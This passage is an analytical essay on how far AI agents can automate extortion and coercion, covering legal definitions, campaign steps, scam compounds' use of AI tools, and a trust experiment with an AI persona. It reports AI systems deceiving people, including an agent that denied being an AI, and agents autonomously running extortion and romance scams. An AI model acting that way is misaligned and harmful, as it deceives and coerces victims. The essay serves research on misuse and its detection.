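# Extortion and Coercion by AI Agents: How Much of the Work Can Be Automated, and What Could Detect It

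## What a coercion campaign involves

Extortion is a demand for money or some action, backed by a threat of harm, such as publishing photographs, wiping files or hurting somebody. A coercion campaign is an organised effort to extort or pressure many people or organisations. For most of history, this took a lot of labour because someone had to find, write to and haggle with each victim. That has begun to change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that a criminal ran with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. It is still unclear how much of an extorter's work such agents can take over, and what could detect them doing it.

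### Extortion, coercion and fraud

Under American federal law, the victim of extortion must consent. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Hobbs Act—Extortion or Attempted Extortion by Force*, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant induced someone to part with property through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear, and that the victim agreed to hand it over. The victim consents because paying seems better than the threatened harm. The US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors includes fear of economic harm, which would cover a company that pays to keep its customer records off the internet.

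In English law, the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. The Act says the nature of the act demanded is immaterial, but the law firm Kingsley Napley points out that another section limits "gain" and "loss" to money or other property, so a demand for sexual images alone will not normally count. The ordinary sense of extortion, which covers demands for actions as well as money, is more useful here, because someone who sends new images to stop the publication of old ones has given in to a threat regardless of the offence charged.

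Coercion is a broader concept than extortion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. According to *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010), most philosophers who write about coercion follow Robert Nozick's 1969 work and treat it as pressure that one agent puts on another's will through threats. On that view, the threat does not have to be real. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, gives the example of a successful bluff, which coerces its target even though the bluffer could not follow through. An extorter can therefore use a convincing fabrication instead of stolen data or a genuine photograph. A fabricated intimate image may work even on a victim who knows it is fake, because other people might believe it is real.

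Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, in order to gain or to cause loss. Making the statement is an offence even if nobody believes it. But for a fraud to earn anything, somebody has to hold a false belief, such as that a woman is in love with them or that a trading platform exists. Extortion needs a credible threat instead, and the victim may have no illusions about the person making it. If the victim learned the whole truth, most frauds would fail immediately, but an extortion based on real stolen files would continue, because the victim already knows the threat is real.

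Many schemes begin as fraud and become coercion. Romance-baiting is a fraud that builds affection over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, found that when victims try to withdraw their money, the operators invent fees and freeze accounts to extract more. By then the victim is paying mainly out of fear of losing everything, not out of affection. Sexual extortion, which means threatening to publish real or fabricated intimate images unless the victim pays or complies, often becomes coercive much faster. An invented admirer obtains the pictures and makes a demand in the next message.

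### The six steps

Whatever the threat, the work breaks down into six steps.

1. Choosing targets. The organiser, meaning the person or group that sets up the campaign and takes the proceeds, looks for people or organisations with money and something to lose.
2. Obtaining or fabricating leverage. Leverage is whatever makes the threat work: stolen data, locked systems, intimate images or a convincing fake.
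3. Making contact and the threat. The message has to reach someone who can pay, and has to persuade them that the leverage exists and that the extorter will use it.
4. Negotiating. Victims stall, plead poverty, ask for proof and make counter-offers.
5. Collecting payment, often in cryptocurrency.
6. Laundering it, so that nobody can trace the money to the organiser.

These steps do not always happen in the same order. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data extortion (stealing an organisation's data and demanding payment not to publish or sell it). One of them downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for login credentials that developers had left inside. An operator who works this way obtains the leverage before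 identifying the victim. In another of the group's intrusions, the operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying, which combined the threat and the negotiation in one step.

Material used as leverage can also be sold. A separate Russian-speaking actor in the same report took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale on criminal forums. An extorter who has another buyer depends less on reaching a deal with the victim.

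### AI agents and degrees of automation

"AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's version, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which stresses that the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". It also notes that people use the term for systems that only call tools, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and systems that adapt over time. The second sense is the relevant one for extortion. In such a system, a program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a mail account. The model outputs the name of a tool and instructions for using it, the program carries out the instructions and returns the result, and the model bases its next output on that result. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

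How much a person does in that loop varies a good deal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. Three levels are enough for describing crime, because investigators working from a victim's network see commands and messages but seldom learn whether a person approved them. A step is assisted when a person does it with AI help, supervised when an agent does it under a person's direction, and autonomous when the agent chains steps together and people only set it up.

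Take an invented campaign. An organiser has copies of the patient files of forty dental clinics and wants each clinic to pay for silence.

| Degree | What the organiser does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Reads the files, picks a sum for each clinic, sends every email and answers every reply | Turns rough drafts into fluent letters |
| Supervised | Reads the proposed demands, drops two, approves the rest and sets the lowest acceptable price | Sorts the files, estimates what each clinic could pay, writes the demands and the replies |
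| Autonomous | Supplies the files, the goal and a payment address, then checks the balance a month later | Everything in between, including when to lower the price and when to give up |

The degree of automation applies to each step rather than to the whole campaign, and one operation can combine two degrees. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a fraudulent network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people, with no person writing the replies. Paid workers appeared in the same feed to handle what the personas could not, such as live video calls. When those workers chatted, a smaller model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. Chatting was therefore autonomous in one part of the operation and assisted in another.

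Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. An organiser may keep approving demands because a mistake would be expensive, and we can infer little from this about what the agent could have done alone. An agent can also be "autonomous", the top degree, without being able to handle every situation. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the scale used for self-driving cars, which ends at Level 5, where the AI handles every security task in all conditions without human intervention. The paper calls that level aspirational. An extortion agent that works through forty dental clinics and fails on the forty-first is far from Level 5, but it could still make its organiser rich.

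### Why extortion is a useful test of misuse

Extortion is easier to study than many other harms that people fear from AI agents, which either have not happened or have no agreed measure of success. Criminals already use AI for extortion, and they measure success by how much victims pay. Payments are an imperfect measure because many victims never report them, but they are far more concrete than "influence" or "disruption".

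The work also suits a language model unusually well, because choosing targets is mostly reading, and threats and negotiations are mostly writing. Gressel and colleagues list the attractions of automating romance-baiting, and nearly all of them apply to coercion too: lower labour costs, many parallel conversations in many languages, and no building full of workers for the police to raid. The need for labour has limited the scale so much that organisers use trafficked people to staff scam compounds, which are guarded sites where many workers defraud people online. If agents can replace workers, this is one of the first kinds of work where the change should be visible.

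Agents may automate less than this, partly because video calls and laundering involve more than producing text. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the International AI Safety Report 2026 documents growing misuse of AI-generated content for blackmail and extortion, but concludes that agents for now complement people rather than replace them. That conclusion concerned agents in general, and criminals may tolerate more failures than employers do, because an extorter who ruins half the negotiations still keeps the proceeds of the rest.

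### What fraud can tell us about coercion

Some of the best evidence on AI and criminal conversation comes from fraud, so it matters how far that evidence applies to extortion. The two crimes seem to share workers. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) reports the UN's finding that trafficked workers power an online scam industry worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The anti-slavery organisation International Justice Mission (IJM, 2025) announced a "likely connection" between these scam centres and the financial sexual extortion of children. The study behind the announcement, *A Potential Nexus Between Forced Scamming and the Financially-Motivated Sextortion of Children*, analysed reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for tips about child exploitation. IJM's cautious wording seems about right.

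Sextortionists and scam compounds also use some of the same tools. Thomson Reuters advises investigators to check sexual extortion cases for scripts, cryptocurrency addresses and investment lures, all of which scam compounds routinely use. An agent that can keep up a persona for a week, switch languages and run hundreds of chats at once would be useful to both.

Gressel and colleagues measured whether volunteers came to trust an AI partner and would do it a small favour. Success rates from romance-baiting should not carry over to extortion, which relies on fear rather than trust. A person who trusts you wants the conversation to continue, but a frightened person wants it to end and may stop answering or call the police. Skill at winning trust is also weak evidence of skill at setting a deadline that the victim believes. In one respect extortion is probably easier to automate, because a threat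 to publish stolen files is just as frightening from a program, whereas a romance scam fails if the victim works out that the lover is a program. Extortion should also be easier to detect, because a filter can recognise a written threat more easily than a scam made up of harmless-looking affection.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Controlled experiments give the best evidence of how much of the work an AI did, because researchers know exactly which system was used and what the people did, and can compare the two on the same task. But no ethics board would let researchers seriously frighten anyone, so tests of coercion use simulated victims or harmless requests. These tests show what a model can do, but not whether criminals use it that way.

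AI companies' incident reports are the best source on real campaigns. The company can read the exchange between the criminal and the model, so it can tell which of them made each decision, something an investigator at the victim's end would find hard to do. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that in the Claude Code campaign the model made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take.

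But the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that those in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common any kind of misuse is. In a separate analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic found that the standard catalogue of attack techniques has no entry for an agent that runs a whole chain of steps by itself, so even a full count would miss that behaviour. Companies also can't see what happens on a rival's model, or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's monitoring.

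Security firms work from the victim's machines and logs, so they can show what happened and how fast, but they have to infer who or what was at the keyboard. They also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, relays Sysdig's account of what was billed as the first ransomware attack that an agent planned and executed from end to end without human direction. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for its return. The absence of a human is about the hardest thing to prove from the victim's side. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, writing for the security firm Bitdefender in November 2026, describes a hybrid attack, some parts of which point to a person at the keyboard. Bitdefender deserves slightly more credence for reporting a human, since an attack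 without one would have made a better headline.

Journalists can interview people who don't appear in any company report, and they sometimes catch a vendor exaggerating. More often they repeat the vendor's claim without the details. In the CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, "linked" could mean that a model translated the ransom note or that an agent carried out the entire intrusion.

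Victims' reports are the least useful source on this question because victims mostly cannot tell whether a person or a machine was writing to them. Even in Gressel and colleagues' experiment, where nobody was frightened and the chats went on for a week, participants who suspected that their partner was a machine had only brief moments of doubt. Victims' reports are still the best source on the harm, and often the only one on what the threat felt like and why somebody paid.

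## Scam compounds and their use of AI

Scammers, unlike their victims, know whether a person or an AI is writing the messages. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 were more senior or specialised, such as team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reached them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and only interviewed people who were physically safe. Someone who worked at a chat desk knows that work well but may know very little about the compound's software team, so the interviews are better evidence of what ordinary workers did than of what the organisers were building.

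### How a compound divides the work

Many compounds resemble office parks. One site may house several "online investment companies" with HR departments and formal training, while the site's managers supply food, beds and protection from the local authorities. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are very large. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a visit to the O'Smach Resort, a complex of about 80 hectares where the papers left behind included a 24-page script for playing a persona.

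Gressel and colleagues worked out who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that HR employees confirmed. They divide romance-baiting into three stages: Hook (first contact), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking the money). About 260 people, or 87% of the staff, worked on Hook and Line. The remaining 40 or so ran the Sinker, set strategy, laundered the proceeds and looked after the technology.

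In the Hook stage, workers send large numbers of opening messages, such as a text that seems meant for someone else. They use the first few conversations to learn each person's age, job, city, family situation, daily schedule and investing experience. A Malaysian survivor said the team then decided whether to continue. It looked for people who had money and seemed easy to manipulate, judging by signs such as loneliness, quick replies and little scepticism. It dropped people who had limited means, seldom answered or kept expressing doubts.

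The filter exists because the Line stage takes so much labour. Over weeks or months, a worker sends the target frequent personal messages, keeps up an invented life story, and becomes part of the target's daily routine. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Her bosses chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. If an AI agent made this stage nearly free, organisers would have less reason to drop anyone. The scams could then harm more people, including some who are now too poor or too wary to be worth a worker's time.

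Once the target trusts the persona, the worker has to hand them over to a senior operator. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers. The senior operator introduces the fake investment platform, lets the target make small gains and sometimes withdraw real money, and presses for larger sums.

A scam compound is much easier to automate in pieces because workers hand over to one another between stages. An agent can be useful without carrying out a whole fraud, as long as it produces what the next person in the chain expects, such as a list of promising contacts or a target who trusts the persona "Ella". If the agent does badly, the organiser can put people back at that stage without changing the others.

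The 87% figure, though, is the share of staff in a single division who did scripted, text-based work. It doesn't measure the share of money that work brought in, or how much of the work had been automated. The researchers judged the work "readily susceptible to automation", based partly on a week-long experiment in which volunteers chatted with an AI agent and with people.

### What the workers used AI for

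From late 2024, the researchers included questions about AI in their interviews with 34 insiders, all of whom said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. They usually copied a victim's messages into ChatGPT, asked for a reply or a translation, and pasted the result back into the chat.

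Gressel and colleagues sorted the uses into those that at least 75% of the 34 reported and those that fewer than 35% reported. The last column gives each use one of the three degrees of automation, based on their descriptions.

| Use of AI | Share of insiders | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing rough drafts, translating, and drafting replies from the chat history | At least 75% | Assisted |
| Swapping faces in brief video calls, to "verify" the persona | At least 75% | Assisted |
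| Writing many variations of the opening message | Under 35% | Assisted, or supervised where software also sends them |
| Parallel chat, in which a model produces replies to several victims at once for one worker | Under 35%, in small tests | Supervised |

By 2025 nearly all workers in the compounds used AI, but it had not replaced them. Insiders reported some automation of the Hook, and the researchers saw it spreading into the early part of the Line, but nobody described an agent that handled the whole Line, let alone the entire fraud. The compounds were interested in the technology. They employed software teams, and an AI specialist at one syndicate said of language models in November 2024, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

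Insiders said cost was the main barrier because, at 2024 and 2025 prices, trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. Model prices have been falling.

Insiders consistently said, however, that the Sinker was too important to delegate to AI, because it is short and decisive, and one clumsy message can waste weeks of work. It also requires improvisation when a victim resists. Their view makes economic sense, because replacing a handful of senior operators would save little, while a small drop in the success rate would cost a lot. But they were judging the models of the time, and some of them presumably had senior jobs to protect.

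### Software built for scammers

Companies have built software to replace copying and pasting, which is slow. *US tech powers global scam industry* (Associated Press, 2026) reports on an investigation with the American documentary series FRONTLINE that drew on tens of thousands of leaked scam-centre files and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers. One of them was Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers had taken to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people from at least 17 countries in a month.

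Contacting 50,000 people a month means reaching nearly 1,700 a day. *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes 16-hour workdays, which would still mean a new person every 35 seconds, so most can have received little more than a greeting. The figure shows how many people one worker could reach in the Hook stage. For the Line, the hundred or so simultaneous chats are more informative. Gressel and colleagues put the usual load at dozens, so the software may have let Koorimannil handle several times as many conversations as a worker without it. But with only his case, the effect of the software can't be separated from that of a four-day deadline and supervisors with electric batons.

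C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) explains how such software works. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates security threats, worked with the Associated Press to examine two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. Koorimannil worked with the first, KT Smart Translation. It connects a worker's social media accounts to four translation services, including ChatGPT and Google Translate, which together cover more than 100 languages, so the worker can type in one language and the target can read the message in another. The program also stores every conversation and can translate it into Chinese, so overseers can follow chats in languages they don't speak.

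KT also includes a role-play chatbot. A worker describes a profession to it, and the chatbot stores the information and suggests replies that fit the part, which would help someone with little schooling pass as, say, an engineer. C4ADS found that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has long since surpassed. Much of the documented use of AI in compounds involves models far weaker than those now on sale, so it is a poor guide to what an organiser could automate with current software.

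The second set came from a company called 007TG. One of its programs puts 15 messaging and social platforms on a single screen, suggests follow-ups and generates automated replies. It also keeps a file on each target, as a sales department does for customers. A worker can check whether a colleague has already spoken to someone. The handover that the insiders described has become a standard feature, which lets a worker transfer a target to another worker along with the history.

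Automated replies could move the Line stage from assisted to supervised, with a worker monitoring conversations that a model conducts. It is unclear whether many workers used them that way, because C4ADS worked from source code, advertisements and a 2024 job notice for a freelance engineer, which show what the software offered but not how people used it. The job notice also listed a requirement for a way to send messages to a person who would check the translation before they went out, which suggests that whoever wrote it didn't fully trust the models.

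The software had paying customers. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, analysed the payments at the request of the Associated Press and FRONTLINE. Most cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly, so an analyst who has identified a seller's wallet can see which wallets paid it and how much money those wallets received from elsewhere. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026), this method linked 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together took in at least $75 million. The payments ran from April 2024 to December 2025. They show that established criminals thought the tools worth buying, but not how much of the $75 million came from using them. The networks might have earned most of it anyway.

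OpenAI and Google told the Associated Press that they had robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their models, and the reporters found no evidence that the companies had broken the law. OpenAI banned three accounts based on what the reporters shared. The significance of this small number is hard to judge, because an account could carry one worker's messages or, if it belongs to a software vendor, those of thousands of workers.

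Vendors can also limit the effect of losing a model by supporting several. Another 007TG program, CloudSeven, could use more than 20 models and providers from the United States, France and China. 007TG closed in December 2025 after announcing that hackers had broken into its systems. C4ADS found that pages that used to advertise its software then directed visitors to a similar tool, whose website Chinese authorities had seized for criminal activity.

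OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned earlier that year. The network very likely originated in Cambodia, and likely operated in or around the border city of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate and write messages to targets, and make promotional images. They may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI doesn't describe any agent conducting conversations by itself, so the group's use of AI seems close to what Gressel and colleagues recorded in 2024 and 2025.

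### Threats against targets and workers

The Poipet network ran romance and investment scams, and some of its members impersonated law enforcement, telling people that they had committed serious crimes and needed to pay fines. Others in the network, or perhaps the same people, used ChatGPT to produce images of forged documents, including legal notices. This is extortion based on a lie. The victim has to believe the lie, as in any fraud, but pays out of fear of prosecution rather than hope of profit.

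ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported from unnamed sources that people held at one large compound in Myanmar ran "digital arrests" and other scams against victims in India and elsewhere. In a digital arrest, callers pose as police or other officials, tell someone that they are under investigation, and keep them on the line, often by video, until they pay. The callers have to perform live, which may make the scheme harder to automate than a week of affectionate texts. The anti-slavery group IJM has also described a "likely connection" between scam centres and the sexual extortion of children, which would be a third kind of threat if it is confirmed.

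None of these accounts gives the share of a compound's income that comes from threats, and none describes an AI agent making threats without human help. But the skills used in other scams do transfer to extortion. OpenAI observes that criminal groups rarely restrict themselves to one type of scam and use whatever stories and tactics they think will work. A compound that had automated its romance chats would therefore already have most of a system for making threats by text, and would mainly need a new script.

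The best-documented coercion in the compounds is aimed at the workers. Koorimannil said that his captors beat him for poor results, and he paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300) for his release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026). Demanding money for his freedom was also extortion. Other workers told Gressel and colleagues that their bosses trapped them in debt by inflating the price of everything, including, one said, "breathing seaside air".

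AI also helps scam compounds manage their workers. In the Poipet network, people used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and to translate discussions of their visas. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. 007TG advertised CloudSeven as a way to watch employees' screens remotely and receive AI-generated reports on their behaviour. C4ADS couldn't establish which AI models, if any, the screen monitoring used, so the advertisement may have been exaggerated. Another 007TG program tracked changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies, which C4ADS thinks managers could have used to judge each worker's performance.

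The same AI models that could replace trafficked workers also give organisers a reason to keep them, by making forced labour cheaper to manage and more productive. Overseers used to need a common language with the people they controlled, or an interpreter they could trust. With automatic translation and monitoring, a few managers can run a workforce from dozens of countries and read everything it writes.

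### Do raids lead to automation or to new sites?

Gressel and colleagues expect automation to become more attractive as governments close compounds, and think it may eventually be the only way to run these frauds at scale. Their argument is plausible, but it assumes that raids make a large human workforce much harder to maintain.

In October 2025, Myanmar's state media announced a raid on KK Park, a notorious scam compound. A weeks-long demolition campaign followed, and the authorities then went after another compound, Shwe Kokko. FRONTLINE reported that SpaceX also cut off more than 2,500 of its Starlink satellite internet terminals there, and that pressure from the United States seemed to be having a swift impact. Yet by June 2026, satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar, according to the Associated Press.

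Cambodia's progress is harder to judge because its government has an interest in the result. Analysts quoted in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) called the well-publicised crackdown it launched in July 2025 a "show crackdown" meant to deflect international pressure. The industry suffered a more serious blow in January 2026, when China secured the extradition from Cambodia of Chen Zhi, an alleged kingpin whom the United States had indicted. In August 2026 the Cambodian government claimed that the country had no compounds left, but a count by Amnesty International contradicted it. Given the 2025 crackdown, the government's claim is weak evidence on its own. Even if the compounds had all closed, their operators could have moved elsewhere, and C4ADS describes the industry as expanding rapidly beyond Southeast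 Asia.

Recruitment is a better guide to automation than the number of buildings, because organisers would need fewer new workers if agents were replacing them. In July 2026 the UN's migration agency warned that criminal networks had trafficked hundreds of thousands of people into scam centres and that its caseload was growing, according to the Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026). The caseload is an imperfect measure of demand for labour, because raids free people who then ask for help, and many of them were recruited months or years earlier. The Poipet network's advertisements are more direct evidence of demand. They offered flights, meals, accommodation and work permits to people willing to come and work as "chatters", the job that a language model should be able to take over first.

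The agency also said that many of the people trafficked were educated English speakers. This is a little surprising because C4ADS argues that translation software lets operators recruit people whatever languages they speak. Perhaps organisers want fluent speakers for calls, where pausing to translate would reveal the deception, or perhaps educated people are more likely to reach an aid agency. Either way, video still creates work for humans. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied used face-swapping or brief stand-ins when a target insisted on seeing someone.

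So far, raids have mostly led organisers to move. That may be because moving costs little compared with what a compound earns, and because local officials have protected many sites and can warn of a raid or let the operation restart nearby. Raids that regularly caught senior staff or seized the money would influence organisers more than demolishing dormitories does. A shift to smaller sites could either encourage or discourage automation. A house with ten workers gains a lot from an agent that does the work of fifty, but it is also easier to hide, which weakens one of the main reasons to automate.

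Technical difficulty now explains less of the delay than it did when the interviews took place. The dating-app network that Anthropic described in 2026 already ran AI personas with nobody writing their replies. Its organisers ran the apps, so they could add personas freely. A compound has to approach strangers on WhatsApp, Telegram or somebody else's dating site, where the platform's owner may notice thousands of accounts behaving alike. Making the AI better at conversation doesn't remove that obstacle, and compounds may still need some people to set up accounts and move targets between them.

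Ari Redbord, the head of policy at TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing criminal money, told the Associated Press that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore", and imagined millions of agents working around the clock. He was describing where he thinks the industry is heading. In 2026, organisers in Poipet were still paying for recruits' flights. If he is right, advertisements for chatters should start to disappear while the number of victims holds steady or rises.

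## A seven-day test of trust in an AI agent and in people

Organisers can replace chatters with agents only if targets trust an agent about as readily as they trust a person. Gressel and colleagues tested this in early 2025 by having volunteers text with both for a week. Their experiment is still the closest thing to a controlled trial of an automated Line stage, in which scammers build trust. But it was small, and some writers have drawn larger conclusions from it than it supports.

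### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited volunteers mainly from the first author's university in India and its networks. After a pilot with four people, 32 enrolled and 22 finished. Those 22 came from 12 countries, and most had degrees. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Nobody told them that one partner was an AI agent. The rules allowed only text, so the agent never had to produce a voice or a face.

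Both partners worked from seven-day plans that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. The conversations stayed platonic but moved from small talk to more personal subjects over the week. On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Installing the app stood in for putting money into a fake investment platform, which the researchers could not ethically simulate.

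The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising. Both models date from early 2025 or before. Either model alone would have made a poor impostor, because a bare language model answers at once, at any hour, in long, tidy paragraphs. It also never writes first and has no memory of yesterday's chat unless another program supplies it. The researchers therefore built software that kept a record of earlier days, spaced out the replies, made the style more casual, and started a new conversation when a participant had gone quiet. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, says in Greenberg (2026), *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, that the agent took "relatively little effort". If so, a syndicate with its own software team could probably build one too.

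After the researchers set it up, the agent held the conversations by itself, so it was autonomous in this one stage. People reviewed the chats twice a day for signs of distress, but they didn't improve the agent's replies.

### Trust and installations

At the end of the week, each participant rated their trust in both partners on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Greenberg, the agent averaged 3.78 and the human partners averaged 3.31. Because everyone rated both, the researchers could compare the two scores within each person, so differences in how trusting people are in general did not affect the comparison. If participants trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap this large would occur by chance in about seven experiments out of a thousand (p = 0.007).

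The overall score is an average of several questionnaires, and the agent did better on some than on others. Its lead over people was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004), where two of the three questions asked whether the partner would want to listen. It also led on felt connection (p = 0.020). Its leads on reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), and on a scale of trust in online conversations (p = 0.085) could more easily have been due to chance. The agent therefore seemed more caring than people did but perhaps no more dependable, and someone deciding whether to hand over their savings presumably wants both.

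When the partners made their requests, 46% of participants (about ten people) installed the agent's app and 18% (about four) installed the person's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test for it. Since the same 22 people received both requests, the result of a test depends on how many installed one app but not the other. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the agent's, then six people installed only the agent's app, none installed only the person's, and p is about 0.03. If only three of the four installed both, the counts become seven and one, and p rises to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Less overlap would raise p further. The agent probably did better, but the evidence is a difference of six people.

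Participants also sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the agent, and one called its company "almost addictive". Some of this must be because the agent was always available to answer and kept looking for reasons to write. The experiment is therefore a less pure test of the agent's charm, but an organiser wouldn't care whether a target liked the agent for its warmth or its availability.

### How the agent survived suspicion

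Some participants wondered whether the agent was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. One found the answers so kind that they asked whether their partner was using AI to write them. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. At other times the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, then apologized for being forgetful, which satisfied them. According to Greenberg, only one of the 22 participants realized without help that a partner was an AI.

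The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked participants which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people who know the truth reinterpret oddities they had explained away. That would explain why a participant might feel that the answer had been obvious all along, but it can't fully explain so many correct answers. If the agent's messages had been indistinguishable from a person's, about 11 of the 22 would have guessed right. The messages contained clues, but participants had no reason to put them together until they were told that one partner was an AI.

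By contrast, in brief chats where a judge talked to a person and a model side by side, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is loose, but people are probably more likely to spot an AI over a week than in a few minutes. Most tests of whether AI can pass as human are short. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, reuses transcripts from a study in which 284 people took part in five-minute rounds. A warning might therefore protect people better than those tests suggest, although a real target has no second partner for comparison.

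### How fair was the comparison?

The human partners were university staff who had received six hours of training and chatted with participants as part of their regular jobs. Judging by the researchers' own account of the experiment, two descriptions of it go too far. According to Greenberg, the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI in fraud, cites the experiment as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators.

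Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these staff lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people in forced labour, and conclude that the staff's performance is "likely" a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can achieve. This reasonably answers the concern that the study exaggerates human scammers' abilities, but it doesn't support the claim that the agent beats them, because more skilled humans would have narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's conclusion that language models "may match humans in building emotional trust" is more modest than its headline numbers.

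Another problem is that the statistical test allows for variation among the people who gave the ratings but not among the human partners. More participants wouldn't have solved this. If one of the staff was a dull texter, everyone assigned to that person would have had a reason to prefer the agent.

The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona had supposedly helped to improve, and which it had first mentioned two days earlier. People may be more willing to try an app as a favour to a friend who worked on it than to take up a game. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests from both partners would have made participants suspicious. That justifies using two apps, but not always giving the agent the same one. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have cancelled out any difference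 between them.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. The researchers say the reasons were unrelated to the study, but elsewhere they mention time commitment and interest, and many scams fail because the target loses interest. If everyone who left is counted as a refusal, the installation rates fall to 31% for the agent and 13% for the human partners, with the agent still ahead.

Participants had to chat every day to get paid, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would hold a stranger's attention. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and add that many people chatted for longer than required. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had a university's assurance that they were decent people, which no scammer can offer. The request to install an app also came from someone on a project that participants had already agreed to help. This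 probably raised the figures for both partners.

The researchers have a better answer to the objection that a week is too short, which is that the Line stage often has to build only enough trust for a handover. A week may be plenty for that, since Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as Ella, had four days.

They also argue that their participants were probably better with technology than most victims, so vulnerable people might be even easier to deceive. That may be true, but people who are comfortable with technology may also be more willing to install an app. The app in the experiment came from an official store, and participants could delete it in seconds. The researchers don't treat 46% as a forecast of how many people would pay, and it shouldn't be read as one.

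### Later and larger studies

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with more people or newer models. Several studies cover parts of it.

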